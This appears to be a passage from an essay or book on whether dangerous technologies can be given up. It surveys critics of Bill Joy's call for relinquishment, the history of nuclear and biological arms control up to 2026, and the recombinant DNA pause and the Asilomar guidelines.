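John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid thought Joy had overlooked the ways society already controls technology. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) accused him of tunnel vision, meaning that he extended a technical trend into the future without considering how people would react to it. Their example was nuclear power. In 1940 a physicist predicted houses and cars that ran on uranium, and as late as 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end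 of the century, but there were only about 100. Cost, technical trouble, protest and regulation had slowed the industry.

Genetically modified crops met similar resistance. A company earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a type of modified maize, but faced hundreds of millions in costs when traces of it turned up in other crops. Brown and Duguid concluded that courts, governments, protest movements and professional bodies shape technology as much as technology shapes them. They wanted new institutions to strengthen these checks on technology, and thought this more promising than asking individual scientists to refuse dangerous work.

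Nuclear power and genetically modified crops both need customers, and a nuclear plant also needs a site and a licence. Protesters have much less influence over a secret weapons programme. Reactors disappointed their promoters, but the United States and the Soviet Union went from atomic bombs to hydrogen bombs within a few years. Resistance to modified crops was also only partly effective, since by Joy's account more than half the world's soybeans already contained genes from other organisms in 2000.

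Brown and Duguid also argued that nothing copies itself without a suitable environment. The first self-copying machines would be fragile and depend on special conditions that people could control. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently limits its own spread. The point about machines is good and fits the later move from free-roaming replicators to fixed factories. The argument is less reassuring about germs, because they already thrive in the wild and a virus could kill millions of people before dying out.

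Brown and Duguid (2000) criticised others for assuming that rapid progress would continue, but they were too confident that the limits of computers would last. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, they wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's learning, language or common sense. AI systems now converse fluently and do many kinds of skilled work.

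The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone could predict the effects of technologies well enough to choose which to give up. In a reply excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asked whether cars had been good for society on balance, and thought people couldn't tell even in hindsight. His objection is strong against judging whole fields in advance but weaker against fine-grained relinquishment, because engineers can often tell whether a machine could copy itself outdoors even if they don't know how nanotechnology will change society.

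Brown and Duguid wanted people to listen to Joy, because they thought a warning can prompt action that prevents the disaster it predicts. But they warned that exaggerating threats does harm. Thomas Malthus's forecast that population would outgrow the food supply helped to justify Britain's repressive Poor Laws, and they feared that exaggerating the dangers of technology might similarly make civil liberties seem expendable.

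### Hughes's case for global regulation

James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, agreed with Joy about the dangers and thought voluntary codes could only buy time. But he did not think a global ban was possible, because countries would not give up technologies with so many peaceful uses. A ban would also stop defensive research, since scientists have to study dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines and detectors. Giving up technology would also leave people more exposed to natural pandemics and asteroids.

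Hughes proposed international agencies with the power to monitor laboratories and verify that countries were following common rules. Violators would face penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. As one example, he cited the geneticist George Church's idea that machines that make DNA should carry electronic locators, be designed not to make dangerous pathogens and be available only to approved laboratories. Some research would need official review before publication. A tax on companies that profit from risky technologies would pay for work on safer designs and defences.

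Hughes acknowledged obstacles to his plan. The United States and Russia had refused to allow anytime, anywhere inspections of their nuclear facilities. Biology and nanotechnology laboratories can be small enough to escape notice, and dangerous AI research may not need a recognisable facility. He admitted that his plan might sound as quixotic as voluntary relinquishment.

Hughes's rules would need an agency that could find and stop every forbidden use of a technology. If bans fail because nobody can detect violations, his rules would fail too. One practical advantage of his plan over a ban is that legitimate researchers could keep working. They would have a reason to cooperate with inspectors, and their skills would remain available for defence.

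### Reynolds's four objections to a ban

The law professor Glenn Reynolds made the most detailed case against prohibition. In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), he argued that a ban on nanotechnology would face four insurmountable problems, which he called definition, concealment, bureaucracy and perfection.

Lawmakers would have to define the ban either too narrowly or too broadly. If they banned only the construction of assemblers, researchers could legally do almost all the preparatory work, and the final steps would happen in secret. If they banned everything that might lead to assemblers, they would stop much of biotechnology and the manufacture of precise computer chips.

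Nanotechnologists could easily conceal their work because they use computers and often build their own microscopes. Inspectors would find no uranium enrichment plant, unusual chemicals or strange organisms. Reynolds expected more recognisable equipment to appear as the technology matured, but thought, without showing why, that a ban would have lost all credibility by then. If the last steps require conspicuous equipment, inspectors could focus on them, and a narrow ban would be easier to enforce than he suggested.

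He argued that relinquishment would require a bureaucracy to approve any research close to the forbidden area. This would slow down honest scientists, who would apply for permission and wait, but do little to stop people already hiding their work.

Reynolds thought the biggest problem with relinquishment was that a ban would have to be perfect. He argued that a ban stopping 99.999 per cent of research would probably do no good if a few projects backed by rogue states survived. He thought it could even make matters worse, because those states would have a monopoly on a powerful technology and nobody else would be able to develop countermeasures.

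He also rejected a halfway policy in which governments would keep the research secret and leave it to the military. American law had treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thought of it, with absurd results. In 1953 a scientist who had worked on the wartime bomb asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a safe to store some new calculations. Because he no longer had a security clearance, he had broken the law by making them. A law against certain kinds of knowledge could put many more people in this position, because far more people work in biology and computing than ever worked on bombs.

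Reynolds preferred modest safety rules and professional self-regulation, modeled on early biotechnology. He accepted that a moratorium on specific kinds of nanotechnology research might be appropriate later. He argued mainly against a ban on the whole field, so his position was closer to Kurzweil's than his talk of insuperable problems suggests.

### How much time an imperfect ban could buy

A simple calculation shows that a ban does not have to be perfect to cause a long delay. Suppose that n groups are trying to build a dangerous technology, and that each has the same independent chance, p, of succeeding in any year. The average wait until one of them succeeds is

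average wait in years = 1 / (1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>)

If 20 groups each have a 2 per cent chance of success per year, the first success takes about 3 years on average. If a ban leaves only two groups, and working in secret cuts their chances to 1 per cent each, the average rises to about 50 years. There is still an 18 per cent chance that one of them succeeds within the first ten years.

The calculation has to include Reynolds's worry about who succeeds. Suppose that two of the original 20 groups are hostile, and that only these two ignore the ban.

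| Outcome within ten years | Without a ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Any group succeeds | 98% | 18% |
| A hostile group succeeds | 33% | 18% |
| A hostile group succeeds before anyone else | 10% | 18% |

The ban almost halves the chance that a hostile group gets the technology, but it nearly doubles the chance that such a group gets it first. Which effect matters more depends on what the other groups could do with a head start. Suppose that a hostile group always causes a catastrophe if it succeeds first, and otherwise causes one unless the others' defences stop it. Over ten years, the ban is then safer unless those defences would stop more than about 64 per cent of the later attacks. Over 50 years, that threshold falls to about 30 per cent, because the hidden groups have much longer to succeed. An imperfect ban is therefore more useful as a way to gain time than as a permanent solution.

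The calculation makes the ban look worse than it should, because it ignores accidents in the other 18 groups, which the ban would prevent, and assumes that nobody uses the delay to prepare defences by other means. But the result also depends heavily on the hidden groups being slow. If states gave them enough money to raise each group's chances to 15 per cent a year, the average wait would be less than four years, and the ban would have gained almost nothing.

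### Clarke on the precautionary principle

Some supporters of a ban would reject such calculations because they think even a small chance of destroying the biosphere is too much. The philosopher Steve Clarke disagrees in a chapter of Sollie and Düwell's *Evaluating New Technologies* (2009), where he distinguishes weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version, under which governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. This version is compatible with weighing costs and benefits, so it cannot justify a ban that fails such a test.

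A strong version of the precautionary principle, close to the strict form that Phoenix and Treder rejected, comes from a 1994 conference on the protection of the seas. It holds that if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about an activity's safety is sufficient reason to stop it. This would justify a ban on nanotechnology, but Clarke argues that strong versions lead to paradox when applied consistently. A ban has a worst case too, since it might give a rogue state the monopoly that Reynolds feared or prevent the discovery of a treatment for the next pandemic. The principle would therefore forbid both the research and the ban.

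Clarke rejects several attempts to escape the paradox. John Weckert and James Moor distinguish between kinds of moral duty, such as the duty not to cause harm and the duty to prevent it, but Clarke finds that this does not help in many crucial cases. Stephen Gardiner turns the principle into a form of the maximin rule, which compares only worst cases. Clarke accepts that this removes the paradox, but thinks it works in far fewer cases than supporters of strong precaution want to cover.

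The philosopher Rupert Read defends precaution in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, arguing that the usual criticisms do not apply to threats whose harm has no upper limit. This could answer Clarke when only one option has an unlimited downside. If a self-copying machine might destroy the biosphere and a ban would at worst delay some medicines, the ban's worst case is less severe. But Reynolds and Hughes both think a ban could leave people defenceless against a catastrophe. If so, both options could end in disaster.

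Joy can avoid the paradox by claiming that the danger is probable, not merely possible. He did write of a "clear danger of extinction", and he quoted estimates of its size. But he then needs evidence for those estimates and must weigh the risk against the dangers of a ban.

### What each side must assume

To prefer a broad halt, Joy has to assume that hidden projects would progress slowly. This is reasonable when a technology still needs many specialists and several unsolved steps. It is much less reasonable once knowledge alone is enough, as Joy expects it will be, so his proposal has to take effect before then. He must also assume that governments can tell which knowledge to restrict while it still looks harmless.

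Reynolds and More's argument holds only if responsible developers can use a head start to build working defences before an attack. If attack is much easier than defence, as Drexler expected with replicators, those developers could develop the technology first and still be unable to protect people. The argument also depends on them avoiding serious accidents and keeping their discoveries from thieves.

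Kurzweil's proposal works only if designers can separate dangerous designs from useful ones. They probably can in nanotechnology, as the design for a fixed factory suggests, but it is harder in biology, where the methods for studying a pathogen are often the methods for making one. Brown and Duguid have to assume that a danger will develop slowly and openly enough for the public to react. Hughes has to assume that powerful states will accept inspections they have so far refused.

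## Atomic and biological weapons as tests of renunciation

Bill Joy cited atomic and biological weapons as precedents for relinquishment, but governments handled the two in almost opposite ways. American officials designed a system for controlling atomic energy that would have made cheating easy to see, but the great powers could not agree to adopt it. Governments did agree to ban biological weapons completely, but they had no way to check compliance, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on an enormous scale.

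### An agency to own the dangerous work

In January 1946 the American government asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity and development agency. Oppenheimer was the only physicist among them. They wrote what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report for a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. The consultants assumed that no adequate defence against atomic bombs existed and that the American monopoly would not last.

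*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) studied in detail, and rejected, the obvious plan of having every country promise not to build bombs and let inspectors check. Peaceful and military work share most of the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what an operator meant to do with the material. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that able people would want such a job. They also expected an agency that only policed others to fall behind on new technology, and inspectors cannot search for a kind of factory they don't know about.

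They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own or run everything that could directly help someone make a bomb. Countries and companies would be allowed to do other atomic work under licence.

| Only the Authority | Countries and companies, under licence |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | Radioactive tracers for medicine and research |
| Enriching uranium | Small research reactors |
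| Making and extracting plutonium | Power reactors that run on denatured fuel |
| Research on atomic explosives | Other atomic research |

Denatured fuel contains added material that makes it hard to use in a bomb. The Authority's own plants would have to make this fuel and would generate power in the process, so the consultants expected the Authority to produce about half of all atomic power.

The plan's main advantage was a simpler test for violations. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out where its ore was going, as they would if countries could mine for peaceful purposes. The consultants also wanted to spread plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have time and means to respond.

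Countries would thus have given up the dangerous work, while the Authority continued it and even studied bombs. The consultants considered a suggestion to abandon atomic energy and forbid further research, but they thought no policing could suppress curiosity. They hoped the chance to work on new power sources and medical research would attract good staff to the Authority.

The plan depended on controlling the world's uranium, which looked feasible when people knew of only a few rich deposits. By the 1950s, only a few years later, uranium had turned out to be more abundant, and Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, concludes that controlling the mines was no longer workable.

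### What Baruch changed and why the talks failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. In his speech *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) kept the international agency but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, and insisted that no country should be able to veto its own punishment. The United States would wait until the controls were working before it stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had.

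Delaying American disarmament was less of a change than it may seem, because Acheson's committee had already written that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. In the last part of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants pointed out that the existing plants would stay on American soil throughout the handover, and that the country would still be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down.

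Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban and disarmament before controls. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit foreign officials and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

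Removing the veto did little to solve this problem. Baruch feared that a country could seize one of the Authority's plants and make a bomb within 12 months, so he wanted quick punishment. But punishing the Soviet Union or the United States would probably have meant a major war, whatever the voting rules. The clause therefore added little security, and it gave the Soviet Union another reason to object.

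In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* traces the Soviet leaders' aims through Stalin's cables. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. A scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether, and a month later Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. Gromyko reflected forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his.

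If Gromyko was right, a better-drafted plan would have failed too. Oppenheimer put much of the blame on the Soviet government, but also criticised American officials for not approaching top Soviet leaders directly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Since the Authority never existed, nobody learned whether its way of detecting violations would have worked. The talks are better evidence of how hard it is for two rivals to give up a weapon they both want when neither will go first.

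### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

Later controls were much more limited. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear material but does not own the world's mines and plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let the IAEA inspect their peaceful nuclear work in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise to pursue disarmament. For the countries without nuclear weapons, the treaty is close to the system of promises and inspections that Lilienthal's consultants had rejected.

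The inspectors work much like auditors. For each plant they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

and they use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb. Measurement errors can hide such amounts in a large plant. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its operators can measure that only to within 1 per cent, 80 kilograms could go missing without the accounts proving anything.

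Plants that a country never declares are a bigger problem. Iraq belonged to the treaty and accepted inspections while it ran a secret bomb programme, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA later gained wider powers to look for hidden sites, but only in countries that sign an additional agreement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

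Still, nuclear work is easier to find than most research, because it needs large quantities of a particular material. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and weapons typically use uranium that is about 90 per cent uranium-235. To get 25 kilograms of uranium-235, even a perfect plant would have to process 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium, and a plant whose waste is still 0.3 per cent uranium-235 would need about 6 tonnes. Satellites can photograph large plants, air samples can reveal what they release, and seismometers can detect underground tests. Summerscales credits such remote methods with breaking a deadlock that had lasted decades because Soviet leaders resisted inspectors on their territory.

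This advantage has shrunk. The wartime enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee were huge and used enormous amounts of power, but the consultants warned that no law of nature required this. Modern centrifuges need far less space and electricity. Iran built one of its enrichment plants inside a mountain, though Western intelligence agencies still found it. Biologists need nothing as rare or bulky as uranium. Supporters of a treaty on AI hope that advanced computer chips could play a role in controlling AI similar to uranium's role in controlling nuclear weapons.

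### Nuclear arms control in 2026

Nine countries now have nuclear weapons: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, three that never joined it (India, Pakistan and Israel), and North Korea. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. That is less than a fifth of the number in the mid-1980s, but the institute expects the total to start rising again.

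No treaty has limited the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the world's two largest, since New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) found little agreement about what could replace it. Talks on a successor had still not begun in late September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. The statement it describes does not limit any country's weapons.

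The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but in May 2026 its members ended a review conference without an agreed document for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the failure largely to a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. American delegates insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA inspection. Several other countries wanted the document to mention that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement.

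The five recognised nuclear powers disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Most countries without nuclear weapons have kept their side of the bargain, and now have less reason to expect the nuclear powers to disarm.

### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, such as vaccines. Three months later he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The country had worked on these weapons since the Second World War and already had an arsenal that included anthrax.

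Nixon's advisers thought the United States would lose little by giving up biological weapons. Germs take days to make people ill, and wind or sunlight can spoil an attack, so commanders could not rely on them in battle. Nuclear weapons could already deter a biological attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would respond with nuclear weapons.

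Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that others could easily copy American biological weapons, a point Joy later cited. Poorer states could then kill on a scale that otherwise only nuclear powers could. Politics also mattered. The use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had drawn protests, and thousands of sheep had died near an army nerve gas test site in Utah in 1968. By renouncing biological weapons, Nixon could answer some of the criticism while keeping most chemical weapons.

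Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons shows that a powerful country can renounce a dangerous weapon without waiting for its rivals. But he thought the United States did not need biological weapons, and he kept the nuclear weapons it relied on. His decision is therefore weak evidence that governments would give up a technology they expect to need.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and now has more than 180 member countries. They may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, or weapons designed to deliver them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war.

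Because the convention bans a purpose, it applies even to organisms that nobody had discovered or made in 1972. It leaves the science legal, so it is a poor precedent for limiting the pursuit of knowledge. It also requires inspectors to judge what equipment is for, since they could find the same fermenters in a vaccine factory and a weapons plant. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan was meant to avoid this problem.

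The treaty provided for no inspectors. The Soviet Union had long opposed inspections on its territory, and Western governments accepted a treaty without them partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the Council's five permanent members can block action.

### The Soviet programme

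The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Soon afterwards it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, told Congress that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. He described stocks of hundreds of tonnes of anthrax and dozens of tonnes each of smallpox and plague. Soviet scientists also developed antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Some of Alibek's figures are hard to verify, but other former participants and Western visitors have confirmed that the programme was very large.

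In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a leak from a military laboratory but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The question stayed open until Meselson and colleagues investigated in the city. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. Meselson and colleagues calculated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak.

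Defectors did more than any treaty procedure to reveal the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. Britain and the United States then privately pressed Soviet leaders and sent experts to some of the sites. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. An agreement that year provided for more visits, but they stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories to Western inspectors. The US State Department has said since 2021 that Russia maintains an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

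Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. Nixon had closed a real programme, but without inspections he could not prove it to people who expected deceit. A country that gives up a weapon unilaterally can therefore make its own laboratories safer without easing its rival's fears.

The United States could tolerate being deceived because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that gave up a technology and had no other deterrent would be in much greater danger if another country cheated. Nuclear weapons also couldn't protect against an accident. Smallpox, unlike anthrax, spreads from person to person, so a similar leak of smallpox could have started an epidemic far beyond one city.

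### Attempts to add verification

After the Soviet programme came to light, members of the convention spent several years drafting an inspection agreement. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. Members did not seriously return to the subject until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention.

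The group hoped to finish in 2025, but CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the group's December session ended without a final report. By August 2026 delegates had approved most of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the nearly finished section on verification mostly lists possible topics for future discussions. Even if members adopted the whole text, they would still have to negotiate any inspections. Members were also divided over trade, with some wanting easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes and others wanting to keep the right to restrict exports, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

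*For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that President Trump surprised the negotiators in September 2025 by promising "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The offer seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to verification. But when American officials hosted a meeting about it that December, they left many questions open (CBW Events, 2025). Software might help inspectors notice unusual purchases or publications, but they would still have to visit a suspicious laboratory and decide what its work was for.

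The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to complete the text before a review conference in 2027. In August the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

### What the treaties may have prevented

The failures of these treaties are easier to count than their successes, because nobody can list the weapons programmes they prevented. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

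The treaty is not the only reason that few countries have built a bomb. Countries that never wanted one had little to lose by signing, so the long list of members is weaker evidence of the treaty's effect than it seems. South Korea and Taiwan both took steps towards a bomb in the 1970s and stopped under pressure from the United States, which they relied on for protection. The treaty probably made that pressure more effective by giving inspectors a right of access and by making a secret programme a breach of a promise. Any estimate of how many countries would have held back without the treaty is guesswork, and Kennedy's forecast may have been too high.

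The effect of the Biological Weapons Convention is even harder to judge. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) quotes António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, crediting the convention with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years. No government now openly claims a right to have biological weapons, which suggests a strong norm. But the military drawbacks that persuaded Nixon to give them up could also explain why other countries did without them. Nixon's decision came before the convention, so American restraint is not evidence that the convention worked. Iraq signed it and South Africa ratified it, but both later ran secret programmes.

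A treaty that some countries break can still reduce the risk of accidents. Suppose that ten countries would have had biological weapons programmes without a ban, and that each programme had a 1 per cent chance per decade of starting a pandemic by accident. The combined risk would be about 9.6 per cent per decade. If eight countries obeyed the ban and two cheated, it would fall to about 2 per cent. The ban would do much less to prevent deliberate attacks, because the governments most willing to use such weapons may also be the most likely to cheat.

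## Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria: pauses called by scientists

Governments led the efforts to control nuclear and biological weapons. Scientists asked for halts in their own fields over recombinant DNA in the 1970s and mirror bacteria in the 2020s, in both cases before anyone was harmed. The recombinant DNA halt lasted seven months and ended with safety rules. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria want a halt with no planned end.

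### What people feared from recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different species, using enzymes that cut it at particular points. One of these enzymes leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces it cuts can join, even if they come from unrelated organisms. Scientists could then put the joined DNA into a bacterium, which copied the DNA every time it divided. By mid-1974 they had put toad DNA into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium.

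Much of the worry came from the use of *E. coli*, which lives in the human intestine and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. If a modified strain escaped, it might spread antibiotic resistance, the ability to make a toxin, or genes from a cancer-causing virus.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already faced this problem in 1971, when he planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The biologist Robert Pollack warned him that the virus's tumour genes might get into *E. coli* and put laboratory workers at risk. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg put off the experiment because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe.

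Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, recounts the episode in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He reports some reassuring evidence: SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines, but the data available by 1973 on several million recipients suggested no change in their cancer rates. He also describes careless laboratories, where many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs and sucked up cultures by mouth through tubes plugged with cotton.

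### The Berg letter

In June 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and a colleague had joined DNA carrying resistance to two different antibiotics. The participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the Academy put Berg in charge. A year later he and ten other scientists published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which became known as the Berg letter. It asked scientists throughout the world to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself.

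The scientists asked for a fine-grained relinquishment: a halt to some experiments, but only careful thought before those that put other animal DNA into bacteria. They wanted the halt to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. They admitted they were responding to "potential rather than demonstrated risk". To help end the halt, they asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year.

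*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that many scientists protested the halt but everyone observed it. It helped that few laboratories could do the experiments, most other work could continue, and the meeting was only months away. Some researchers still gave up work they had already begun. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped making new plasmids (small rings of DNA that can move between bacteria) and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions.

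### The Asilomar meeting

In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Sixteen journalists also attended, having agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

The scientists disagreed sharply about the danger. James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, had signed the Berg letter but now wanted the work to resume without strict rules. The biologist Sydney Brenner challenged the audience to say whether anyone believed the work carried no hazard. On the third evening, lawyers explained that scientists could be liable for accidents and that the government would insist on a say in the rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had started. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly, by a show of hands, to resume work with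 safeguards. Four or five people, including Watson, voted against the final statement.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended matching the strength of containment to the estimated risk. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment uses weakened organisms that are unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry the new DNA) that cannot easily spread.

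| Estimated risk | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | No eating or smoking, laboratory coats, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | No sucking up cultures by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that creates sprays | Existing vectors allowed until safer ones arrive |
| Moderate | Gloves, more use of safety cabinets, air pressure that draws air into the room | Organisms and vectors much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
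| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air | Rigorously tested organisms and vectors that grow only in the laboratory |

Berg and colleagues wanted some experiments to stay on hold because no existing containment seemed good enough. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of any culture that could make a harmful product. They expected to raise or lower the risk estimates as they learned more.

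### The 1976 guidelines and their relaxation

The day after the meeting, a new NIH committee adopted the meeting's statement as interim rules for scientists with federal funding. The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. Everyone had kept the voluntary agreement for seven months, but Fredrickson admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that it was weakening by June 1976, less than two years after it began.

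The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a physical level, from P1 to P4, and a biological level, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion bacteria, so if all of it escaped, about 10,000 might survive. Weakened bacteria could therefore add to the physical barriers but not replace them, and large volumes needed extra care.

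At first the guidelines applied only to research supported by the NIH, but this was most recombinant DNA research, and the NIH could withdraw its money from anyone who broke them. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that other federal agencies soon adopted the same rules and most companies followed them voluntarily. Members of Congress proposed legal controls ranging from laboratory licences to a complete moratorium. None became law, though some states and cities made their own rules. The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA research. Another plaintiff sued to block a study designed to measure the risk, and lost.

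Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed revision within six months, but they included no procedure for amending them and hardly changed for two and a half years. At a workshop in 1977, scientists reviewed the evidence on K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and dismissed the fear that it could become a dangerous gut germ. New guidelines, which took effect in January 1979, exempted many experiments and set out how to amend the rules. In 1981 the NIH exempted research with K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of recombinant DNA studies. The next year its advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the remaining rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The original halt lasted only seven months, but it took more than six years to remove most of the restrictions that followed.

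### How large the hazard was

Scientists have since carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented hazard to public health, according to *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004). As a rule of thumb, if something has never happened in n independent trials, its chance per trial is probably below 3/n. For 100 million experiments without harm, that gives an average risk of less than 3 in 100 million per experiment.

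Precautions cannot fully explain the safety record, because by 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated and some schools taught them. Scientists also learned that genes move between species in nature, so the new technique was less unnatural than it had seemed. But a few experiments could be very dangerous even if the average one is safe. The record is strong evidence that joining DNA from different species is not dangerous in itself, but much weaker evidence about the risk of deliberately adding dangerous genes to a germ that already causes disease.

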